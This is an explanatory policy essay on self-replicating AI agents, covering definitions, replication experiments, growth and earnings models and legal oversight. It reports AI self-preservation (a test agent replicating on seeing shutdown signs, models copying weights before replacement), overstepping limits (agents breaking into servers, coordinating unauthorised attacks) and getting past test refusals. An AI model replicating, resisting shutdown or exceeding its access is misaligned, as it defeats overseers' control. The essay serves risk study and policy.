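# Whether the law should permit self-replicating AI agents, and where oversight should begin

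## What a self-replicating AI agent is, and four versions of the question

A self-replicating AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without a person approving each copy. The copy can then do the same. Programs that copy themselves are decades old, but ones that can also plan, write code and pay bills are new, and researchers have now produced simple examples in laboratories. Governments therefore have to decide whether anyone may release such an agent onto the internet, and which AI systems somebody should examine before that happens. "Self-replicating AI" can mean several different things, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

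### Models, weights, harnesses and agents

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Once training has set those numbers, anyone with a copy of the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Fortune) and have to run in data centres. Small models have a few billion. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and rent out access. Other developers publish the weights of some models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download.

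A model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the program around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. (Some writers call all or part of this program the scaffold.) *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the combination as a loop. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, perhaps by running a command or making a payment, and the outcome goes back to the model as new text. By the report's account, this loop makes a system an agent, so a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not one.

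### What counts as self-replication

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai set two conditions for self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The system must plan and carry out the whole process without human help, and the replica must have the same functionality as the original. The second condition excludes an agent that only installs a different model on a server. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the weights, the application code, and the supporting software that lets the model run to arrive on the other machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, add that the copies must be able to repeat the process, so that replication can produce a lineage rather than a single extra copy.

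Ordinary cloud software also makes copies. When a million people open a chatbot at once, the provider's systems start more instances of the model, then close them when traffic falls. The operator's rules determine when and where each instance starts, and the operator can switch them all off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproduction from this kind of scaling by whether each new instance runs independently and can itself earn, adapt and reproduce. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment that gives an agent the job of balancing load across machines and tests whether it copies itself to do so. If it does, the result may look just like automatic scaling on the operator's screen, even though the agent chose to make the copies.

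An agent that needs computers, electricity and an operating system made by other people still seems to fit the definition of self-replicating. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) argues that no known organism would meet a definition that ruled out such dependence. A virus, for example, relies on its host's entire metabolism. The self-reproducing machines that the mathematician John von Neumann described in theory also relied on the rules of the space they occupied. The dependence still matters a good deal for law, because everything an agent needs from others is a point at which somebody could stop it.

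### Copying the weights, or only the instructions

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy everything, including the weights, but an agent that uses a provider's model cannot copy the weights, because they never leave the provider's servers. In their tests of agents running on Claude and GPT models, Air and colleagues therefore had the agents install the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, so strictly speaking the agents were not copying their own model.

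An agent that rents its model can still copy the rest of itself. The essay *Personality self-replicators* uses OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, as its example. The text files that hold an OpenClaw agent's instructions and character, and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents, total about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files upload in well under a second, while the model takes more than nine days. The copy then connects to a rented model and continues with the same instructions.

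The two routes leave different people able to intervene. A company that rents out a model can refuse to serve a troublesome agent, if it notices. *Personality self-replicators* points out that the agent may then switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model. The researchers behind *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) ran theirs, inside a contained network, on an open-weight model and a single local graphics processor, so no vendor could monitor it or cut it off. The routes also differ in how a lineage changes. A copied weight file is exact, and Hintze argues that a lineage of exact copies cannot evolve. Text files are easy to alter, so *Personality self-replicators* expects variants to appear and the ones that spread best to multiply. (A model could also reproduce by training a successor, but Hintze judges that a large model cannot yet feasibly do so by teaching its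 offspring.)

### Where the concern comes from

The older worry is the computer worm, a program that spreads between computers without a user's action. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a research post from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that a worm with a model inside could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. It would also have no central point to shut off. In a small survey of experts for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the median probability given for a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents supposed the capability was widely available.

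The other root is a 2023 report by the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; the team later became the research organisation METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for four abilities: making money, whether by freelance work or by crime; turning money or other resources into more computing power; installing its own weights and harness on new systems and improving itself; and recognising when a strategy is failing and trying another, which is different from evolution across generations. ARA is therefore broader than self-replication, because an agent might be able to copy itself but have no way to pay for its servers.

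Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left the ability to escape from the developer out of their definition. If somebody leaked or stole the weights, the agent would have nothing to escape from, and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful for assessing the risk in that case. The agents they built on GPT-4 and an early Claude managed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the team judged them far from capable of ARA. The researchers worried about how to bound the risk from a later system, which might have years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

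### Ability, inclination and two loose words

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether an agent *can* replicate, from propensity, whether it *tries to*. Most of the experiments test capability. In the 2023 tests, when a model refused a task, the human overseers replaced its refusal with a sentence announcing that it would make a plan, and let it continue. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected to Anthropic's 2026 experiments because the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread and had left the target machines open without a login. His first objection is valid for propensity but has little bearing on capability. The second does bear on capability, since an unlocked machine is an easier target. Weak propensity gives legislators limited reassurance, because where anyone can download a capable model, a person can tell it to replicate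 in one line of instructions.

People also confuse "rogue" with "self-sovereign". Rogue replication, as Reid and colleagues use the term, produces a population of agents that outlives its task and keeps running without anyone's authorisation. A self-sovereign agent, as Qu and colleagues use the term, pays its own running costs and needs no operator to keep going. An agent can be one without being the other. A developer may deliberately release a self-sovereign agent as an experiment, in which case the agent is authorised and so not rogue. Copies that a company believes it has switched off may keep running at the company's expense, which makes them rogue but not self-sovereign.

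### Four versions of the hypothetical

A self-replicating AI agent copies itself from computer to computer without a person approving each copy. Whether that should be legal depends on how the agent gets its machines and who, if anyone, is legally responsible for it. In the table, an "accountable person" is an identifiable human or ordinary company that is legally responsible for the agent and can stop it.

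| Version | How the agent gets machines | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks into them | Possibly an attacker, possibly nobody |
| 2 | Rents them lawfully with money it earns | Nobody owns it |
| 3 | Rents them lawfully with money it earns | An accountable person |
| 4 | Uses only its owner's systems | The owner |

An example of version 1 is an agent that spreads through cheap television boxes in strangers' living rooms without the owners' consent. The case for permitting such an agent looks hopeless, but the newsletter Import AI (2026) raised the possibility that people may need to release agents of their own to act as white blood cells against hostile ones. A defender of this kind belongs in version 1 if it cleans up strangers' computers uninvited, however good the motive, but not if it works only on machines whose owners invited it.

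Version 2 involves no break-in, because the agent pays for its hosting. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents that keep running after their owners die. Such an agent sells analysis or trades, takes payment into its own digital wallet, and spends the income on the computing it needs to keep running. If it runs on hardware that seals its keys, even the person who deployed it can't stop it. Suppose one of the copies cheats a customer. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and usually look to its developer, deployer or operator. Here the operator is dead, and responsibility is spread thinly over a model provider, a chip maker and a network of computer owners, so the customer has no clear defendant to sue.

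*Personality self-replicators* gives a deliberately ordinary example, which is the closest to version 3. Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself on a commercial hosting service. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, copies its files across and starts the second instance. Alice pays the bill, which makes the case simpler than one where the agent covers its bills from its own earnings, and she can delete the server in the morning. A flat ban on self-replication would make this an offence. The case is harder if Alice gives a standing instruction to make copies whenever they would be useful, and wakes up to find two hundred of them. She is still accountable for them, though, which distinguishes this case from version 2.

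In version 4, an insurer's claims-handling agent might start five more copies of itself overnight, on the insurer's own servers, to clear a backlog. Reid and colleagues call this setting singular governance, meaning that one organisation governs and can reach every agent. Copies that ignore their resource quotas may still crowd out other services. In an ordinary case like this, a criminal prohibition would be an odd tool, because the loss falls mainly on the insurer, which has the motive and the means to deal with it.

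An agent can move from one version to another. If Alice dies and the agent's own income covers the payments, version 3 becomes version 2. If that income then dries up, the agent may turn to stolen computing because it is cheaper than rented computing. Qu and colleagues expect this kind of change because an agent that adjusts its methods to maintain its revenue may find that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended this.

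### Permission and oversight

Drift of this kind is one reason to keep two legal questions separate. The question of permission is whether a given act of copying is allowed, and who is liable if it does harm. The answer depends on conduct: whose machine it was, whether the owner consented, and who sent the agent. The question of oversight is which systems somebody must test, register or monitor *before* they have done anything. Since there is no conduct yet to judge, the answer has to depend largely on what a system could do. The ARA threshold concerns oversight, so it made sense for Kinniment and colleagues to define it by ability.

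Deciding whether the law should permit self-replicating agents does not settle where oversight should begin. A legislature could outlaw version 1 and still not know which models an inspector ought to test. It could also permit version 3 and require Alice to register an agent above some level of ability. Qu and colleagues give a reason for not relying on liability alone. As copies change their strategies and produce copies of their own, harmful acts become harder to trace to any person, so penalties after the fact become somewhat less effective. They also suggest preventive measures, such as watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental.

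Advance oversight needs a definition of what it covers, and the existing definitions are loose. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, cites a source acknowledging that agentic AI had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025. Singapore's governance framework has a working definition, roughly systems that use AI agents to plan across several steps towards set objectives, but the review notes that the framework still lacks a generally accepted definition of an agent. If that wording triggered legal oversight, it would cover the insurer's claims software and Alice's assistant as well as the worm in the television boxes.

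## What an agent needs to copy itself, and what tests have shown

Oversight based on what a system can do requires a way to measure its abilities. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tasks that tests the parts of self-replication separately. Air and colleagues list the parts as obtaining resources, getting a copy of the weights out, deploying the model on new computers, and persisting there. An agent has to do all four for its copies to keep making copies. Which part an agent fails at depends heavily on the conditions the testers choose.

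### The four steps

An agent starts with its instructions and perhaps an account or some money. To obtain resources, it must rent or break into a machine on which it can run commands. The RepliBench agents could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled with sellers' identity checks. The machine must also be powerful enough to run the model. The smaller Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested each ran on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest took two of the newer H100s. An agent that gets into an office laptop can use the computer, but the laptop could not run a model of that size.

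To obtain the weights, the agent needs access to the file and must end up with a complete copy on the new machine. If the model is closed, the agent has to take the file from the developer's servers, which the RepliBench agents managed only when the security was simple. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file. In some of the runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website that hosts models, instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. The file is still large, at about 54 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion weights.

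Deployment means getting the model file to run on a machine and answer requests, and connecting a harness to it. *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, calls this the most underestimated step. The agent has to choose software that suits the hardware, match component versions and diagnose errors specific to that machine, and a single error it can't resolve ends the attempt. People who install models at home often spend an evening on the same problems.

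Persistence means that a copy still works a week later, even after a restart or an attempt to delete it. The agents tested in RepliBench struggled to set up anything that robust. Most later experiments record a success as soon as the copy answers a request, so they provide little evidence about persistence. Persistence also depends on whether the copy can keep paying for its server.

Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the RepliBench tests, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The measure was generous because it gave the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This is a reasonable measure for a security test, because an agent that fails can often try again, but a model can score high and still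 fail often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model now.

RepliBench also scored its tasks separately, so its results don't give the chance of completing the whole sequence, which can be much lower than the score for any one step. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives figures for one study of an AI worm in his newsletter, Import AI. The agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, which works out at roughly 37% for a full attack. Copying was the easiest step, probably because the researchers had supplied some ready-made tools for it. Without such tools, copying has often been the hardest step.

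### Copying only the instructions and memory

An agent that rents its model, such as one running on OpenClaw, avoids most of the engineering needed to copy itself. It has no weights to move, and it can run on a cheap server because the model runs elsewhere. The harder part is the account with the model's provider, which somebody has to open and pay for.

Text can spread between AI systems even without an agent setting up machines for it. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which hostile text copied itself across applications built on language models. They treat this as a different threat from the one they study, because no model moved. The text depended on applications that other people had already installed, so anyone running one could have stopped it there.

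The text files a copy inherits can make it more capable. Zhou and Freeman tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, which had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), by another Chinese outlet, 量子位, explains that when an agent got stuck, the system started a fresh one and gave it the error logs, the notes and a record of what its predecessor had tried. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% in the first to between 61% and 84% in the later ones, with no change to the weights.

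Hintze argues that a lineage of exact weight copies cannot evolve. That may be true of the weights, but the lineage can still improve if it keeps notes. It is less clear how widely these gains would apply, since notes about one television box may be useless on a camera, and notes can also preserve mistakes. An inherited record of failures helped the small model, but the researchers also let it ask a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. According to 量子位, this made no difference because the small model couldn't work out what to ask.

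### Copying to a machine the agent can already reach

In the earliest experiments to test the whole process, researchers told the agent to copy itself. In December 2024, the team at Fudan University reported that an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had made a working copy of itself in 50% of its trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B had done so in 90%. A larger study in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models from the main open-weight families.

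The researchers ran ten trials for each model. They told the agent to replicate itself, but not how, and gave it access to a second machine simulated on the same physical server. That machine had only basic software, so the agent had to work out what was missing and install it, copy its weights and harness across, and start both. Models with more than 70 billion weights had two hours. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and responded to requests.

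Eleven of the 32 models succeeded, but that count includes a model with 14 billion weights, the smallest to succeed, which did so in only one of ten trials. One success shows that self-replication is possible, but the standard margin of error for that model's success rate runs from about 2% to 40%. The trend across models is more informative. The success rate rose to 70% for a model with 123 billion weights, and only models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of AI ability, succeeded at all. The Fudan team found that success was most closely linked to scores for reasoning, language and following instructions, which are general skills that a developer could not easily leave out.

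The agents did fairly modest work, of the kind a junior system administrator does. They used a command line to copy files, start programs, write short scripts and check for errors, and no one was trying to keep them out. Still, they made and revised their own plans, and some did things the researchers had not expected, such as shutting down other programs that were in the way.

The Fudan team then made replication harder by cutting the new machine's disk space, restricting its network and removing some of its tools. In a second scenario, the team told the agent to avoid termination. In a third, an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and nobody instructed it to replicate. The team reports successful runs in all three. The third is the most relevant to propensity, but that agent also had a long-term goal that a shutdown would have interrupted,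 which gave it a reason to copy itself.

Not long before, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a more reassuring conclusion from tests in which their flagship models completed only a few of the component tasks. The models Fudan tested ranked well below those flagships on public scoreboards. The Fudan team points out that neither company published enough about its harness for others to repeat the tests. Fudan's own harness prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to write down what it still lacked. The tasks also differed, so the harness may not fully explain the difference in results. Even so, an official who relied on such a test would be judging the model and harness together, and a developer with a weak harness could honestly report that a capable model had failed.

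### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested an agent that, unlike those in earlier tests, had to find its own way into a server before installing a model and harness there. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, most inside isolated simulated machines. In the main test, the agent faced one server running a deliberately flawed web application.

The table gives the results. A run counted as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests.

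| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Refusals | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
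| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT agents were copying Qwen's weights, so their scores measure how well they could break in and install another developer's model. The 81% for Opus 4.6 does not mean that Claude replicated itself. Air and colleagues included these models as a rough guide to what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

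Progress was quick in every family. Opus went from 6% to 81% in nine months. Qwen3.6-35B produced working copies where its predecessor of the same size had produced none, so better training can raise this ability without a larger model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the table probably understates what a current model would do under the same conditions. Comparisons between families are less reliable, because the Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent, partly to save working memory, whereas each Claude or GPT agent did everything in one session.

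Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%, while Opus 4.6's only falls to 73%. It is right to exclude refusals from a test of capability. They have some value in practice, but a user who is refused can reword the request or run it again.

Most of the agents broke into the server far more often than they left a working copy on it. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent then found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control in 81% and left a working copy in 13%. Much of the gap arises because the targets were easy to break into. Each had a single flaw of low difficulty and no further defences, so the break-in rates are a poor guide to how the agents would do against a well-run company's servers. The installation rates should apply better to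 other machines, if they have a suitable processor and enough disk space.

A lineage also requires copies that can copy themselves. Air and colleagues saved the machines that Qwen3.5-122B had set up and used them as starting points against new targets. The end-to-end success rate was 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third. Multiplying these by the 19% for the first gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of making all three copies if each is attempted once, though an agent with time to spare could make more attempts.

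The team also tested self-replication on real rented servers instead of simulated ones. The researchers started the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions and did not intervene again. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a full copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment with the last copy ready to continue.

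This chain meets the strict definition of self-replication, because each copy had its own weights, harness and instructions and could work without the machine that made it. But it is a single success under favourable conditions, so it does not show how often such attempts would succeed. The researchers had rented all four machines, made sure each had a data-centre processor, and given each the address of the next target. An agent on the open internet would have to search for such machines, and their owners would probably notice that an 80-gigabyte processor was no longer available.

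All 22 versions of the instructions told the agent to break in and replicate, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an agent would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they cite other work on that question. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the language models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and came under operational pressure. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when they learned that they would be replaced. These attempts took place in staged settings, and no one has yet combined them with the break-in tests.

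### Cheap devices and small models

Data-centre processors are expensive, and somebody usually monitors them. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could spread without one. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece and connected them. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, takes up about 13 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, so no single box could hold it. Each box held a slice of the model, did its part of the calculation and passed the result to the next.

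The model ran on the boxes at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At that speed, a 300-token step, around 225 words, would take nearly 13 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of steps to install a model. 量子位 notes that the researchers divided up the model and set up the boxes by hand. The demonstration tested whether the hardware could run the model and involved no replication.

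A smaller model avoids the delay but is much less reliable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a model with 1 billion weights on a home-automation computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It generated about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times faster than the television boxes, and passed six of eight simple checks. It was instructed that it could control three devices and must refuse any other request, but it issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A version with 4 billion weights would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. The test used only six prompts on one evening, so it is only an illustration, but an agent that makes this kind of error would have trouble with a long installation.

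Zhou and Freeman then tested the installation step directly. Qwen3.5-9B got a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware, from a hobbyist's circuit board to a Mac and a PC with a powerful gaming card. This is good evidence that a small model can often handle deployment, at least as a separate task.

The final experiment combined the steps on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Nolan reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed every step. According to the original post, models stronger than GLM-5.2 could do it too.

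CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which did best in Palisade's tests. CAISI did not test replication, but the comparison suggests that anyone can now download the weights of a model with the level of skill behind the 81% result. Unlike an agent running on Opus, one running on GLM-5.2 could copy its own model if it found large enough hardware.

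In the eight-machine test, the agent again installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of its own model. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiment doesn't show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere, and by the strict definition they are right. Llama 3.1 8B was among the 32 models in the Fudan study, where no model with fewer than 14 billion weights succeeded, so there is little reason to think it could have kept spreading on its own. The result is closer to a harness that spreads while its model stays in one place, and whoever hosted that model could have stopped every copy at once.

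Other objections concern how easy the test was. The researchers left the devices open to anyone on the network and had removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, the software executive who objected to the open machines, added that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs. In a post quoted by Nolan, he called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the results as an upper bound because of the open access.

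The open access would make the test nearly worthless for a target like a bank, but it matters less for cheap household devices, which ordinary malware already infects in large numbers. 量子位 gives the example of Kimwolf, a network that peaked at more than 2 million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand television boxes and cheap routers. The objection about the controlling model is harder to answer, because the replication was driven by a different model from the one on the television boxes, and it ran elsewhere. Nobody has shown an agent installing copies of itself while generating only 0.39 tokens a second.

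Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to narrow quickly, projecting that models with up to 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests by the end of 2026. These models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. According to 爱范儿, the projection assumes that small models will keep gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Some news reports shortened this to a warning that AI could be copying itself across household devices within months. The original post says only that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after" small models match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests.

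Extrapolating from a general score is reasonable, because replication tracked general ability in the Fudan study. It could still mislead, because small errors that barely affect a benchmark of short questions matter more in a long sequence of steps. Palisade's results suggest that size alone doesn't hold small models back. Qwen3.6-27B is under the 30-billion line and had already copied itself across three borders in May, though on processors that each had 20 times as much memory as one of the boxes. On cheap devices, the same model would need a dozen or more working together, and would have to recover whenever somebody unplugged one. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman, who wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

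## Whether copies can pay their way and spread faster than they are removed

Even a complete rogue replicator would be a minor problem if people deleted its copies faster than it made them. A single unwanted copy wastes a little of somebody's money and time. A population that replaces its losses is more serious, because deleting any one copy makes no lasting difference. The danger therefore depends on how fast the agent copies itself and how fast people remove the copies. If the agent rents its machines, its copying rate depends on money.

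### Copying against removal

The standard formula for a population that grows or shrinks at a steady rate is

N(t) = N0 × exp((b − d)t)

Here N0 is the number of copies at the start and t is the time in days. The copying rate, b, is the average number of new copies each existing copy makes per day. The removal rate is d, so a copy lasts 1/d days on average.

Suppose the population doubles every four days if nobody removes any copies. Then b is about 0.17 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4), and 100 copies become about 18,000 in 30 days. The table also accounts for removal. All of these figures are illustrative.

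| Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| No removal | about 18,000 |
| 20 days | about 4,000 |
| 10 days | about 900 |
| 5.8 days | 100 |
| 5 days | about 45 |

Growth stops only if each copy lasts less than about six days on average. If defenders take ten days to remove each copy, the number of copies still grows ninefold in a month. Qu and colleagues describe the same condition, saying that a lineage persists if it brings working copies online faster than others take them down.

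Luck matters when there are few copies. In the simplest random version of the model, where a copy lasts ten days on average, a lineage that starts from one copy has about a 58% chance of dying out by itself. If it starts from ten, the chance is below 1%. Removing the first few copies is therefore far more effective than removing the same number later.

Neither the copying rate nor the removal rate would stay fixed for long. The agent that Air and colleagues tested across four countries made three copies in under three hours, much faster than one doubling in four days, but the researchers had given it the address of each target. Without those addresses, an agent must search for machines, and suitable ones become scarcer as it uses them up. The removal rate may be close to zero until somebody notices the problem, and then rise sharply.

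### Copies that help one another

The formula also assumes that a copy does no better in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) drop that assumption in *Ecology of AI Agents*, drawing on the ecological finding that some animals survive better in groups. In a 1932 experiment, for example, goldfish kept together outlived a goldfish kept alone.

In their model, N agents work together on one attempt to gain computing resources. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same period it loses a fraction μ of its members. The population grows, on average, when the chance of success is greater than μ/κ. For agents that work independently, that chance is the same in a large population as in a small one, so adding agents cannot turn decline into growth. For agents that share what they find, the chance rises with N:

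p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

A group of N_ref agents has been through testing and succeeds with probability p_ref, while β measures how much agents gain from collaborating. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population at which growth begins:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a laboratory tests a group of 16 agents. The group succeeds 10% of the time but would need 20% to replace its losses, so it looks safe. They assume that larger groups do only slightly better (β = 0.035), so doubling the group to 32 lowers the chance of failure from 90% to about 88%. A population of more than about 463 would still grow, although no individual agent had become more capable.

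The threshold of 463 agents is an example, not a prediction, and it is very sensitive to β. The paper's fits of β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software security test range from 0.025 to 0.069. With the rest of the example unchanged, those values give thresholds from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. Each fit uses three data points, and the test did not involve creating new agents.

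The model's results also depend a good deal on the assumption that one success yields new agents in proportion to the population. This is reasonable if the agents face a shared obstacle and can all start copies once they get past it. If a success instead yields a fixed number of machines, additions level off while losses keep rising with the population, so growth must stop at some size however well the agents collaborate. The model also assumes that machines never run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, though neither assumption could hold indefinitely.

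Crawley and Tanaka also work through cases where coordination becomes a bottleneck. If the group's useful work levels off as it grows, no population in the example can grow when β is below about 0.026. If crowding makes large groups less effective, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow.

Agents have already collaborated. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, they set up a message board on OpenAI's internal systems, shared security weaknesses there and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations. OpenAI has also run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of no more than 16. Whether or not a threshold exists, a test of 16 agents is weak evidence about a group more than 600 times as large.

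### What a copy must earn

An agent that rents its machines has to save up before it can copy itself:

days between copies = cost of starting a copy / (daily income − daily running cost)

Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run and $100 to copy, which covers a server and some working money. The running cost matches the figure of about a dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, but the other figures here are illustrative. An agent that earns $30 a day has $6 to spare and can copy itself about every 17 days. One that earns $49 a day can do so every four days, while one that earns $23 can't make any copies and stops when its savings run out. If every copy earns the same amount and spends its whole surplus on copying, the population doubles about every 17 days in the first case and every four days in the second.

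Income per copy will probably fall as the copies multiply, since they offer the same skills to the same customers. If customers spend $10,000 a day on some kind of work and each copy costs $24 a day to run, that market can support only a little over 400 copies, even if starting a copy is free.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tests this kind of arithmetic in a simulation. Its software follows fixed rules, without a language model, to rent a server with Bitcoin, share freely licensed videos from it and, when it has enough money, rent and set up another. Each server costs €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day.

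In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet still grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. The money would have rented one server for about 3,060 days, but the fleet spread that time over more machines. Rapid growth in the number of copies is therefore poor evidence that they can support themselves, because they may only be spending their starting money faster.

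In the other run, the fleet had an income and mostly stayed between 40 and 80 servers for 510 days. But Dogariu and Pouwelse set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated payment network lost about half of the payments. The run shows that the copying process works when money is plentiful. It provides no evidence that customers would pay for the fleet's storage, which would cost roughly ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse expect the buyers to be people whose material other services won't carry.

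Each server also inherited a setting, with small random changes, for how much money to keep in reserve before making a copy. After day 200, the half set to keep less in reserve reproduced about 50% faster while income was flowing and survived at least as well when it stopped. The pauses in income were short, so larger reserves may not have had time to help. Servers with lower reserve settings left more descendants, so a preference for faster copying arose without anyone having to design it.

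The fleet was less independent than it looked, because every server checked a single code repository once a minute and installed any update it found. Whoever controlled the repository therefore controlled the whole fleet.

### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues, including the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, call an AI agent self-sovereign if it can pay its running costs from its own earnings, work without real-time oversight, move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change. They arrange these properties in four levels, with agents at each level harder to stop than those at the level below.

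| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools while a sponsor pays | Ending the program or revoking its accounts |
| 2 | Earns enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its host or account, whatever its balance |
| 3 | Copies itself to new hosts | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Revises its own methods and code | Removing copies faster than it makes them, while its tactics change |

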